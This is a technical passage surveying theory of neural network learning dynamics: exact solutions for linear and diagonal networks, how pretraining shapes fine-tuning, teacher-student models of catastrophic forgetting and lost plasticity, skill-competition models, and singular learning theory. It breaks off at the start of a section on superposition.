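*Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) solves exactly for how a two-layer linear network moves from one task to another, provided there is enough data to determine the new task completely. The single-stage solution cannot do this when the tasks have different modes. The paper handles this case by following products of the weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves. The product W₂W₁ is the function the network computes, while W₁ᵀW₁ and W₂W₂ᵀ describe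 how similar its internal responses are to one another. Together these products obey a matrix Riccati equation, a quadratic differential equation with a known solution.

The solution assumes whitened inputs, enough hidden neurons, and balanced layers, with W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, which is the matrix version of u² − v² = 0. Under these conditions, the network reaches the best solution to the new task from all but some special starting points. Its final function and the similarities between its internal responses depend only on the new task, not on the old one.

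Prior knowledge can still affect the speed of learning, but it does not always help. Braun and colleagues trained networks on a hierarchy of living things, then on a new set of features, such as colours, that followed a tree of the same shape. The networks learned the second hierarchy no faster than networks with random weights of a similar size.

Learning was slowest when a network had to reverse something it had already learned. Swapping the features of two neighbouring items, such as the canary and the salmon, reverses the sign of the mode that distinguishes them. In the product example, suppose u = 1 and v = −1, so the output is −1, and the new target is 1. Gradient flow shrinks both weights equally and leads them to the saddle at (0, 0), where learning stops. In simulations, rounding errors push the weights off this path, but only after a long delay. A network with a single layer of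 weights has no such saddle and relearns without the delay.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the solution to networks in which one layer is larger than the other by the same amount in every hidden direction. Training conserves this imbalance, which lets the network avoid the saddle. For example, the weights (2, −0.5) also give an output of −1, but u² − v² is 3.75, so the speed factor u² + v² never falls below 3.75. The output reaches half its new target after about 0.36 units of time.

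The imbalance also affects what a trained network can do with new information. Take three networks that have fully learned the features of the canary, salmon, oak and rose, and that differ only in the balance between layers. Each now learns that the canary has a heart by training a new set of output weights from zero, while all its other weights stay fixed. The resulting "has a heart" output for another item depends on how similar the network's hidden response to that item is to its response to the canary. The exact solution gives these values:

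| Larger layer | Canary | Salmon | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (balanced) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Output layer, by a wide margin | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Input layer, by a wide margin | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three networks give identical outputs for all the original features, but two of them extend the new fact to the salmon more than to the oak, while the third doesn't extend it at all. A layer that starts with very large weights barely reorganises during training, so most of the task's structure ends up in the layer with smaller starting weights. The new output weights can use that structure only if it is in the input layer. Dominé and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a larger hierarchy, where generalisation improved as the output layer's starting weights became larger relative to the input layer's.

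### The cost of an unfamiliar feature

The exact solutions for two-layer networks assume that the new data determine the whole task, which is rarely true. Developers usually pretrain a network on a large, broad data set and then fine-tune it on a smaller one. Many sets of weights fit the smaller data set equally well, and pretraining can help determine which one fine-tuning reaches.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied this situation in diagonal linear networks. These networks give each input feature its own weights and never mix features. The output is a weighted sum of the features, and the coefficient of each one is

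β = w⁺v⁺ − w⁻v⁻.

The hidden weights w and output weights v form a positive and a negative pathway, so the coefficient can start at zero without the network being stuck at a saddle.

Both training stages continue until the network fits its data perfectly. Pretraining enlarges the hidden weights of the features it uses. Before fine-tuning, Anguita and colleagues set all the output weights to a common value γ and replaced w⁺ and w⁻ for each feature with their sum, so that the two pathways cancelled and every coefficient returned to zero. After this reset, only the sizes of the hidden weights still reflected pretraining. Larger hidden weights make a coefficient grow faster during fine-tuning, as a larger u² + v² did in the product example.

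Two more numbers describe the weights before pretraining. Their overall size is c, while λ compares the layers and runs from −1, when all the weight is in the output layer, to 1, when it is all in the hidden layer. (This λ is unrelated to weight decay.) Anguita and colleagues proved that, of all the coefficients that fit the fine-tuning data, gradient flow selects the set with the smallest total penalty. A feature with coefficient z contributes

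q_k(z) = (√k/4) [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) arcsinh(2z/√k)].

The value of k differs between features. If pretraining gave feature d the coefficient r, then for γ = 0

k_d = [2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + r²/c²))]².

A non-zero γ adds a term proportional to γ² inside the outer brackets. A larger k lowers the penalty for using a feature, so the penalty falls as the feature's pretrained coefficient grows in magnitude.

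With c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a feature that pretraining did not use has r = 0 and √k = 0.04, so the penalty on a fine-tuned coefficient of 1 is about 1.81. For a feature that pretraining learned with coefficient 1, √k is about 2.02 and the penalty on the same fine-tuned coefficient is 0.23. If the fine-tuning data consist of a single example in which both features equal 1 and the target is 1, any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit it. Minimising the penalty gives the feature learned in pretraining a coefficient of 0.98 and the other feature 0.02, whereas without pretraining each would get 0.5.

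### Reusing old features or selecting new ones

The penalty also affects how many features the network uses. If it grows like z², spreading a coefficient over many features gives a smaller penalty than concentrating it in one. If it grows like |z|, spreading does not reduce the penalty, and the network tends to fit the data with few features. This is an advantage when only a few features matter. The exponent, which Anguita and colleagues call the ℓ-order, always lies between 1 and 2.

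A similar number measures how much a feature's penalty depends on pretraining. It is 0 if the feature's pretrained coefficient has no effect on the penalty, and −1 if doubling that coefficient halves the penalty. Anguita and colleagues proved that this number and the exponent always add up to between 1 and 2. A network therefore cannot have both the strongest preference for few features (an exponent of 1) and the strongest dependence on pretraining (−1), which add up to 0.

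In the worked example, the familiar feature has an exponent of 1.89 and a dependence of −0.88. Changing λ from 0 to −0.99 changes these to 1.23 and −0.23. The penalty on the unfamiliar feature falls from 7.8 times that on the familiar one to 1.9 times. With λ close to −1, most of the initial weight is in the output layer. The hidden weights remain small even after pretraining, and resetting the output weights removes most of what the network learned.

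Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes, using "rich" for a preference for few features and "lazy" for the lack of one.

| Regime | Exponent | Dependence | Settings | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | 1 | 0 | λ near −1, small γ | A few features, none used in pretraining |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | 2 | −1 | Small c, λ near 1 | The same features as pretraining |
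| Lazy, independent of pretraining | 2 | 0 | Large c or large γ | None of the tasks compared |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Below 2 | Below 0 | Small c and γ, intermediate λ | A small subset of the pretraining features |

The last column comes from tasks with known solutions, in which pretraining used about a tenth of all the features. Anguita and colleagues predicted the errors with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Simulations of networks with 5,000 features agreed with the predictions. When pretraining had too little data to find the right coefficients, a negative λ could help even if both tasks used the same features, because it made mistakes from pretraining easier to correct.

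### Tests on image networks and transformers

Anguita and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-18, which they pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in the image collection CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two. They imitated a negative λ by shrinking the initial weights in all but the last part of the network. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the benefit did not increase steadily with the amount of shrinkage. Making all the initial weights larger reduced accuracy, as the theory predicts for a larger c. Shrinking the final layer before fine-tuning, which imitates a smaller γ, helped when there was a moderate amount of fine-tuning data.

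Smaller early layers also helped when the researchers fine-tuned on pictures of house numbers, switched to Adam, or pretrained on 60 classes and fine-tuned on 40. In the original experiment, fine-tuning compressed the last layer's activity into fewer dimensions, nearly all of which were already present after pretraining. The researchers expected this from a network that reuses a selection of its old features.

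They also pretrained small transformers, the networks behind language models, on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They then fine-tuned them on nine moduli (the numbers at which counting restarts), including some from pretraining. Smaller initial weights in the embedding layer, which turns each number into a vector, generally led to lower errors. Moduli that shared no prime factors with those from pretraining were harder to learn.

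These experiments support the prediction that the relative size of the layers matters. They are weaker evidence for the trade-off, because the researchers could not control how many features the tasks shared or how many each task needed. ResNets also use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity and largely cancels the size of the weights before it. Starting with smaller weights then mainly means that each step changes them by a larger proportion, so the benefit may come partly from faster learning in the early layers.

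### Why a feature's sign can matter

The penalty q_k is the same for positive and negative coefficients, so it doesn't depend on whether a feature keeps the sign it learned in pretraining. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, reached a different conclusion by leaving the pretrained coefficients in place. They write each coefficient as a product uv and let the imbalance between layers approach zero. A new feature with coefficient z then has a penalty of |z|. An inherited feature has no penalty if it keeps its pretrained sign and a penalty of 2|z| if it changes sign. To a first approximation, the size of the pretrained coefficient doesn't affect the penalty.

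Reversing the sign of a pretrained coefficient takes about twice as long as learning a new feature because of the saddle at (0, 0). Suppose u² − v² is 0.000002 for every feature and the fine-tuning task requires a positive coefficient. The coefficient can become positive only if u + v grows, which it does exponentially. For a new feature, u + v starts at about 0.0014, but for a feature with a pretrained coefficient of −1, it starts at 0.000001 and must grow about twice as far on a logarithmic scale.

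Anguita and colleagues removed this preference for old signs by setting both w⁺ and w⁻ to their sum. When pretraining gives a feature a positive coefficient, w⁺ is larger than w⁻, so the difference between them records the sign. The sum preserves how strongly pretraining used the feature but not its sign. They did this because a preference for old signs would have obscured the effect of shared features. The two results are compatible because they describe different procedures. Resetting only the output layer, as developers often do when the classes change, would not make the two hidden weights equal.

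Keeping the coefficients can greatly reduce the amount of data that fine-tuning needs. Suppose s of the d available features matter for the new task, and m of these are missing from the pretrained network or have the wrong sign. Declèves and colleagues proved that if there is no noise and the pretrained network uses no irrelevant features, a number of examples proportional to s + m log d is enough to recover the right coefficients with high probability. With d = 10,000 and s = 50, this expression is about 511 when m = 50 and 96 when m = 5.

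The penalty also doesn't apply to irrelevant features from pretraining while they keep their sign, so it does nothing to remove them. Without noise, enough data will eliminate them anyway. With noisy data, Declèves and colleagues could guarantee only that training, if stopped at the right time, would find all the relevant features and add no new irrelevant ones. Those from pretraining may remain, and in general more data won't guarantee their removal.

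### What the linear models leave out

A linear network cannot build complex features out of simpler ones, as a convolutional network does when it combines edges into shapes. This may be why the linear models don't reproduce the difference between blurred images, which did lasting harm, and upside-down images, which did not. The balanced linear network also wrongly predicts how changing labels affects training. Swapping the labels of two items can stall it at a saddle point, yet convolutional networks recovered easily after Achille and colleagues shuffled all the labels. Random noise in SGD and unbalanced layers would help a real network avoid the saddle point.

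Diagonal networks are even simpler because their features are fixed in advance. Two tasks either share a feature or they don't, so pretraining can't produce a nearly right feature for fine-tuning to reshape. Dense linear networks can reshape their features, but the exact solutions for them require whitened inputs and a special relation between the layers.

These models also cannot explain why raising the learning rate after a bad start led to a better solution in Pawlak's experiments. In gradient flow, the learning rate only sets how fast the network moves along its path, so raising it would bring the network to the same solution sooner. The explanation must therefore involve something that gradient flow omits, such as the finite size of the steps or the noise in SGD.

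## Two-layer nonlinear networks: specialisation and overwriting

The hidden neurons of a linear network have no distinct roles, since rotating their activity can leave the output unchanged. Nonlinear neurons don't allow this because each responds to a particular direction among the inputs, so a network can divide a task among them. In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla published a method for following how this division develops. They used a teacher-student model, in which a student network trains on the outputs of a fixed teacher network. The researcher chooses the teacher's weights, and so knows which structure the student should find.

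### From thousands of weights to a few overlaps

The student has K hidden neurons and computes

f(x) = h₁g(λ₁) + … + h_K g(λ_K), with λ_k = w_k·x/√D.

Here x is a list of D inputs, each drawn independently from a normal distribution. The vector w_k holds the weights into neuron k, h_k is its output weight, and g is an S-shaped function. The teacher has the same form, with M neurons, weight vectors w*_m and signals ρ_m.

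The inputs affect the two networks only through the signals λ and ρ. These signals follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, so their covariances describe them completely:

q_kl = w_k·w_l/D, r_km = w_k·w*_m/D, t_mn = w*_m·w*_n/D.

The overlap q measures the lengths of the student's weight vectors and their similarity to one another, r measures how well each student neuron matches each teacher neuron, and t never changes. Together with the output weights, these numbers determine the student's average error. If both networks have two hidden neurons and 10,000 inputs, the student's 20,000 first-layer weights reduce to seven changing overlaps.

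The overlaps also determine how fast they themselves change. Each SGD step, on a fresh example, shifts w_k by a multiple of x and so shifts r_km by an amount of order 1/D. When D is very large, the randomness of individual examples averages out. With time τ measured as the number of steps divided by D, this leaves

dr_km/dτ = −η h_k ⟨g′(λ_k) Δ ρ_m⟩,

where Δ is the student's output minus the teacher's and the angle brackets denote an average over inputs. If g is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve, every such average has an explicit formula in terms of the overlaps. The equations then form a closed system that a computer can solve without simulating the network. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, compared the solutions with a single simulated network of 10,000 inputs and found close agreement.

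### The plateau and the split

In these models the error usually falls, stalls on a plateau and then falls again. On the plateau, the student's neurons are nearly alike, and each overlaps about equally with every teacher neuron. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved how this happens in a small case in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*. The teacher and student each have two ReLU neurons, and the teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at most 90° apart. All output weights equal 1, and training follows gradient flow on the average error.

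Suppose the teacher's vectors are at right angles. A student with tiny weights has a loss of about 0.66. The student's two neurons barely affect each other at first, so each turns towards the direction that best matches the teacher's total output, which lies midway between the teacher's vectors. Both neurons grow along this direction until each has length 0.76 and the loss has fallen to 0.089. The student has removed 87% of its initial loss by learning what the two teacher neurons have in common.

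This point is a saddle, and the loss can fall further only if the student's neurons separate. Near the saddle, a small difference between them along the line joining the teacher's vectors grows as e^(0.60t). Making the initial difference ten times smaller without changing the overall size of the weights therefore prolongs the plateau by about 3.9 units of time. Eventually each student neuron matches a different teacher neuron and the loss reaches zero. Li and colleagues proved that this happens from almost every starting point, so the initial weights determine only which student neuron matches which teacher neuron in the end.

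Larger networks can take longer to specialise. In Li and colleagues' model, with random weights of a fixed typical size, the plateau lengthens by about 2.3 units when the number of inputs rises from 100 to 10,000. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) found that when the student has more neurons than the teacher, the plateau's length is proportional to the number of student neurons, but its height does not change.

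Specialisation can also fail. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) studied two-neuron ReLU networks. When the teacher's output weights had opposite signs, some starting points led both student neurons to converge to the same teacher neuron, leaving the other unmatched. Every run succeeded when the output weights had the same sign and the teacher's vectors were at right angles. The starting point can therefore affect the function the network learns as well as the arrangement of its hidden neurons.

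### Changing the teacher

To study forgetting, Lee, Goldt and Saxe trained a student network on one teacher, then switched to a second. Each teacher had one hidden neuron, and the student had two, enough to learn both tasks. The two tasks shared the student's first-layer weights but had separate output weights. The first task's output weights stayed fixed after the switch, so any rise in error on that task came from changes to the shared weights. The similarity V between tasks was the cosine of the angle between the teachers' weight vectors, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical features.

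Forgetting was worst at intermediate values of V. With V = 0, the student forgot nothing at first and little afterwards. With V = 1, the first task's error rose quickly after the switch, then fell back to a fairly low level. The result matched earlier experiments by Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu on deep image classifiers.

Similarity between the tasks helped the student start learning the second one but could hinder it later. Every student improved at first, then reached another plateau. Only those whose two tasks were nearly unrelated escaped it. The others remained stuck, even though a student with random initial weights could learn the second task without difficulty.

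*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) proposed a mechanism for the peak in forgetting. At the switch, one student neuron has learned the first task and the other is almost inactive. The student can reuse the first neuron, recruit the second, or do some of both. In the solutions to the equations, the more similar the tasks were, the faster the first neuron moved after the switch and the more slowly the second moved.

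A short calculation shows why this can be worst in the middle. If the experienced neuron turns fully to match the second teacher, the first task's error rises from 0 to

1/3 − (2/π) arcsin(V/2).

This is 0.33 for V = 0, 0.17 for V = 0.5 and 0 for V = 1. Reuse would do the most damage when the tasks are unrelated, but the student then mostly recruits the spare neuron. When the tasks are nearly identical, it reuses the old neuron with little damage. At intermediate similarity, it reuses the old neuron substantially, and the damage is also substantial.

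Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found a similar pattern in two-layer networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They varied how similar the second task was to the first by blending the two tasks' images and labels. To measure a neuron's importance, they silenced it and recorded how much the error rose. One or two neurons dominated the first task, and these neurons generally mattered more for the second when the tasks were more alike.

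Replaying examples from the first teacher throughout the second stage did not solve the problem, and intermediate similarity remained the hardest case. In that case, resetting all the weights before training on the mixture gave lower errors on both tasks than continuing from the trained network. Learned structure can therefore hinder learning even while the old task is still part of training. Strongly penalising changes to weights that mattered for the first task worked better than replay at intermediate similarity, but worse when the tasks were very similar or very different.

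### Forgetting before and after specialisation

Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate similarity. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) extended the equations to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that freezes the old weights and trains a small correction to them. The student had ten hidden neurons and each teacher had five. When the task changed before the student had specialised, the student forgot most at intermediate similarity under both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but it forgot less with LoRA. When the task changed after the student had specialised, LoRA no longer reduced forgetting relative to full fine-tuning, and forgetting decreased steadily as the tasks became more alike.

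This second result seems to conflict with the earlier work, in which one of the student's neurons had already specialised in the first task. But Lee, Goldt and Saxe compared forgetting after equal amounts of training, whereas Marchetta and colleagues compared specialised students once they had learned the second task equally well. The two studies also used different numbers of neurons, so it isn't clear which difference removed the peak.

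Marchetta and colleagues also froze the neurons with the largest output weights for the first task. This reduced forgetting while allowing similar progress on the second task. Freezing random neurons or the least important ones worked much less well. They then tested the idea on a ResNet-18 that learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100 images and then ten new ones. Full fine-tuning caused the most forgetting, and LoRA combined with freezing caused the least, as in the solved model. Knowing where the old structure is therefore helps protect it, and restricting the size of the update is not enough by itself.

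### Shared features, conflicting rules

Similarity between tasks combines several properties that can have opposite effects. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) separates them in a theory of wide, deep networks that can be applied to real data. The theory averages over the weight settings that fit the newest task, favouring those close to the previous weights, rather than following each training step.

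If all tasks share the same output weights, a simplified version of the theory gives the first task's training error after the second task as

F = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule).

The first quantity, γ_RF, measures how much the tasks rely on the same features. The second, γ_rule, measures how similarly they use those features. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1 on this scale.

Suppose both tasks use the same images, each labelled +1 or −1, so γ_RF = 1. If the labels are also the same, γ_rule = 1 and there is no forgetting. Reversing half the labels makes γ_rule zero and raises the error to 2. If the tasks rely on entirely different features, both quantities are zero and there is no forgetting. Forgetting is therefore worst when tasks share features but need different rules. The hidden features are fixed in this simplified theory, so conflicting rules can cause forgetting even when no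 hidden neuron changes its role.

The formula accurately predicted forgetting in task sequences built from CIFAR-100 images, handwritten characters and pictures of clothing. Networks with more hidden layers, up to nine, forgot less after one new task because depth reduced the conflict. Over long sequences, forgetting accumulated more slowly in deep networks but could eventually reach a level similar to that in shallower ones.

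Separate output weights for each task reduce forgetting but can create a different problem. With one hidden layer and a very strong penalty on changing its weights, the outcome depends on the number of training examples per hidden neuron:

| Examples per hidden neuron | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | No forgetting | Usually generalises, but fails close to 1 |
| Between 1 and 1/γ_sim² | No forgetting | Fits its training data but fails on new data |
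| Above 1/γ_sim² | Some forgetting | Generalises |

The number γ_sim measures overall task similarity, and the table assumes it is positive. In one experiment, Shan and colleagues made the second task by scrambling some of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, which gave γ_sim = 0.56 and an upper boundary of 3.19. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons would remember the first task perfectly but fail to generalise on the second if each task had between 1,000 and 3,190 examples. With a weaker penalty, the network can learn both tasks reasonably well while forgetting a little.

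### When a network can no longer learn

Loss of plasticity means that earlier training has left a network less able to learn new tasks than a freshly initialised one. It differs from forgetting because the network may still perform well on everything it learned before.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, proved that two kinds of structure can trap gradient descent. The first is a frozen neuron, which sits on a flat part of its response curve for every input, so its incoming weights receive no gradient. The second is a group of duplicate neurons, as in the theory of Zhang, Saxe and Latham, which stay identical whatever the new task. Joudaki and colleagues showed that momentum and Adam cannot separate exact duplicates either. Noise in the gradients can separate them, and so can dropout, which silences random neurons during training.

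They also trained several kinds of network on 40 successive image-classification tasks. As training accuracy fell, the share of inactive or duplicated neurons rose, though this is only a correlation. Ordinary training rarely makes neurons exactly identical, so the practical question is how hard it is to separate neurons that are very similar.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, studied a network with two ReLU neurons, two inputs and six trainable weights. The first task depends on a single direction, so training on it turns both neurons towards that direction. The second task is to output the length of the input vector, which works best if the neurons point in opposite directions. The error cannot fall below 0.59 while the neurons remain aligned, but it can fall to about 0.19 if they separate.

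Weight decay shrinks the angle δ between the neurons during the first task, roughly as e^(−λT), where λ is the strength of the decay and T is the length of training. With λ = 0.05 and T = 400, an initial angle of one radian shrinks to about two billionths of a radian. Under gradient flow this causes only a modest delay, because the angle grows again on the second task at rate 2/π − λ, or 0.59, and the network recovers after about 34 units of time.

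SGD behaves differently because it sees only a few examples at a time. Two ReLU neurons at an angle δ respond differently in kind only when an input activates one and not the other, which happens with probability δ/π. On all other inputs, both neurons undergo the same linear update, and weight decay continues to draw them together. Before any such input appears, the expected number that SGD will ever encounter is about

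bδ/(πλη),

where b is the number of examples per step. For the angle above, with b = 16 and η = 0.001, this is 0.0002. Training for longer hardly helps, because the informative inputs become rarer as the angle shrinks.

Zhao and colleagues ran both methods from the same 64 trained networks and counted how many learned the second task within 200 units of time:

| Length of first task | Full gradient | SGD |
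|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 100 | 64 | 64 |
| 200 | 64 | 59 |
| 300 | 64 | 20 |
| 400 | 64 | 7 |

In a separate test with an initial angle of 0.0001, increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 raised the recovery rate from 8% to 94%. Turning off weight decay during the second task also let more runs recover as training continued.

Weight decay erased the effect of the starting point in the two-weight example with a sum, but here it helps give the first task a lasting effect. The result also shows that equations that average over all inputs can be accurate over any fixed period and still miss a failure that depends on very rare examples. However, Zhao and colleagues proved their result only for two neurons, and in a wider network other neurons might learn the new task instead.

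### What nonlinearity adds and what the method costs

In a balanced linear network with enough data on the new task, training history mainly affects how fast the network learns. The nonlinear models add lasting failures, such as two neurons settling on the same role or a student never leaving its second plateau. Features in these models can also change direction, unlike those in diagonal networks trained in two stages, so a new task can overwrite a feature that an old task still depends on.

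The standard equations rest on strong assumptions. The inputs must be random and unstructured, whereas the pixels of a photograph are highly correlated. Each example appears only once, so the student cannot memorise its training data. The number of hidden neurons must stay small while the number of inputs grows without limit. Even under these assumptions, the number of quantities to track grows quickly with the number of neurons. Ten student neurons and two five-neuron teachers require 175 changing quantities under full fine-tuning, and researchers usually have to solve the equations numerically.

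Other methods relax some of these limits. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2025) derives explicit bounds on forgetting in terms of the number of training steps, examples, tasks and hidden neurons. Its networks have one hidden layer of neurons that square their input, and its tasks consist of artificial clusters in unrelated directions. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) treats deeper networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but it describes what an optimal learner could extract from the data. Both this theory and that of Shan and colleagues cover larger networks, but neither follows gradient descent step by step, so they can't show how long a plateau lasts or when two neurons separate.

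## Models that track skills or solutions instead of weights

Unlike the overlap equations, coarser models don't describe individual hidden neurons. Some track only how well a network performs each of several skills. Singular learning theory instead compares whole solutions by how well they fit the data and how much of the space of possible weights they occupy.

### The domino effect

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a two-layer network on two unrelated tasks, one of which appeared in the data ten times as often as the other. In each task, the network had to work out whether the number of ones among a few particular bits of its input was odd or even. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, although its gradient was a tenth of the size and we might therefore expect it to take ten times as long. The network began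 to improve quickly on the rarer task only once it had mastered the common one, which Liu and colleagues call the domino effect.

Their Geometry model gives each skill i a direction tᵢ in weight space. The skill's level is the distance the weights have moved in that direction since the start of training:

sᵢ = (θ − θ₀)·tᵢ.

The level sᵢ of skill i runs from 0 (no progress) to 1 (mastery). The loss is the sum of pᵢ(1 − sᵢ)² over all skills, where pᵢ is how often skill i comes up. If the directions are at right angles, gradient descent improves each skill independently, at a rate proportional to its frequency. A skill that comes up one-ninth as often then takes nine times as long to learn, and there is no domino effect.

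The effect appears with sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. If one skill's gradient is much larger, it determines the direction for nearly every weight, so the other skill makes little progress until that gradient has shrunk. As Liu and colleagues made the second skill rarer, the ratio of the two learning times levelled off at 2 with sign descent. With SGD it kept growing in proportion to the ratio of frequencies, and with Adam it grew more slowly.

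The skills must also share weights. In a test with four skills of very different importance, sign descent improved all four at the same pace when each had its own weight, but one after another when each depended on all four weights. The cause therefore differs from that in linear networks, where stages come from multiplying two layers of weights and appear under plain gradient flow.

### Competition between skills

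The Resource model drops the directions and keeps only the competition. If uᵢ = 1 − sᵢ is the part of skill i still to be learned, then

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀).

The product pᵢuᵢ represents the size of the skill's gradient, and the fraction is its share of the total. The constant η sets the overall speed, and N₀ represents effort that goes to no skill, for example because of noise.

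Two properties make the equations easy to solve. Dividing one skill's equation by another's shows that, at any given time, uᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same for every skill. If N₀ = 0, adding the equations shows that the sum of the skill levels rises at the constant rate η.

For two skills with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, and with η = 1 and N₀ = 0, the first property gives u₂ = u₁^(1/9). When the first skill reaches 90%, u₁ is 0.1 and u₂ is 0.77, so the second skill has reached 23%. The two levels add up to 1.13, which is also the time taken. The second skill reaches 90% at time 1.90, which is 1.7 times as long as the first skill took. The table compares this with gradient descent in the Geometry model.

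| Frequencies | Second skill when the first reaches 90% | Ratio of times to 90%, Resource model | Ratio with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 23% | 1.7 | 9 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2% | 2.1 | 99 |

Wasted effort limits this advantage. For a skill of frequency p, it adds (N₀/ηp) ln(1/u) to the time needed to reduce the unlearned fraction to u. With N₀ = 0.003, the value Liu and colleagues fitted to their standard simulation, learning 90% of a skill takes an extra 0.07 units of time at a frequency of 0.1 and an extra 6.9 at a frequency of 0.001. The time needed to learn a very rare skill is therefore still roughly inversely proportional to its frequency.

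The Domino model is the extreme case, with no waste and each skill far more common than the next. The network learns one skill at a time, and each takes time 1/η to learn.

### Tests on trained networks

Liu and colleagues trained 100 networks to output the squares of two numbers, the second of which was zero in 99% of the examples. The networks almost always took at least twice as long to learn the second square as the first. When the researchers split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each number, it learned both squares in about the same time in most runs. This supports the idea that the delay comes from competition over shared weights.

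A skill can also start late because it builds on others. In another experiment, a network learned whether the number of ones was odd or even in each of two pairs of bits, and in all four bits together. It began learning the four-bit task rapidly just after it had mastered both pairs. When the four-bit task used unrelated bits instead, the network took much longer to learn it. The Resource model could imitate the first result only with an extra factor that held the four-bit skill back, and the second only with a change in that skill's frequency from 0.0045 to 0.08 partway through training. These adjustments describe the learning curves but don't predict them.

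For 500 skills whose frequencies follow a power law, pᵢ ∝ i^(−α), the Domino model predicts that the loss falls with the number of training steps S as S^(−(α−1)). If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the loss would fall as S^(−(α−1)/α). Results for networks trained with the best Adam settings lay between the two predictions.

The domino pattern may also be weaker in networks that store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a student network with superposition learned all 1,024 features in parallel, while one without it learned features in sequence.

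### Whether the network can lose a skill

In the Domino model and the basic Resource model, skill levels never fall. If a skill disappears from the training data, its frequency becomes zero, but its level stays the same whatever else the network learns. These models therefore cannot represent the forgetting seen in teacher-student networks.

In the Geometry model, learning one skill can erase another if the skills' directions are not at right angles. Suppose t₁ and t₂ have length 1 and t₁·t₂ = −0.6. Training on the first skill alone moves the weights one unit along t₁, which raises s₁ to 1 and lowers s₂ to −0.6. Training next on the second skill alone moves the weights 1.6 units along t₂, which raises s₂ to 1 but lowers s₁ by 0.96, to 0.04, so the network loses nearly all of the first skill.

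Such conflicts are unavoidable when there are more skills than dimensions. Liu and colleagues simulated up to 100 skills in ten dimensions, and some skills ended below their starting level because more frequent skills pushed the weights the other way. The Resource model behaved similarly once its equations included the overlaps tᵢ·tₖ.

Even so, the Geometry model has no path dependence in its skills. Its loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so if the final data contain both skills, gradient descent eventually reaches the same skill levels from any starting point. In the example, both return to 1. Training history has a lasting effect only in directions that no skill uses, such as the difference w₁ − w₂ in the two-weight example. Liu and colleagues list convexity among the model's limitations and also note that the model leaves out overfitting and gives no method for identifying the skills in real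 data.

### Fit and volume

A model with several separate solutions can describe a network that settles on a poor one when a better one exists. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides a way to compare these solutions. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner that starts with a probability for every setting of the weights (the prior) and updates these probabilities as it sees data. After n examples, the updated probability of a setting w (the posterior) is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss.

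To compare two solutions, we add up these values over all the similar settings around each one. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the total, so the solution with the lowest free energy has the most probability. When n is large,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient.

The second term comes from volume. After n examples, the posterior gives substantial probability to settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest. If the volume of settings within ε of the lowest loss shrinks as ε^λ, the volume at ε = 1/n is roughly n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ ln n. For a single weight with loss w², the settings within 0.0001 of the minimum span a width of 0.02, and λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, they span 0.2, and λ is 1/4.

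A solution that determines all d weights has λ = d/2, and redundant weights lower λ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that simplicity in this sense means a smaller λ, not fewer weights.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a learning coefficient 5 higher. The better-fitting solution has the lower free energy when 0.01n exceeds 5 ln n, or above about 4,170 examples. The switch is sharp because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 4,000 examples the simpler solution is about 4 times as likely as the better-fitting one, and at 4,400 the better-fitting one is about 8 times as likely. The formula omits smaller terms that can move the crossover. For example, a constant difference of 5 in free energy would shift it by more than 500 examples.

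### Polygons in a small network

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network that squeezes its input features into fewer hidden dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. It computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

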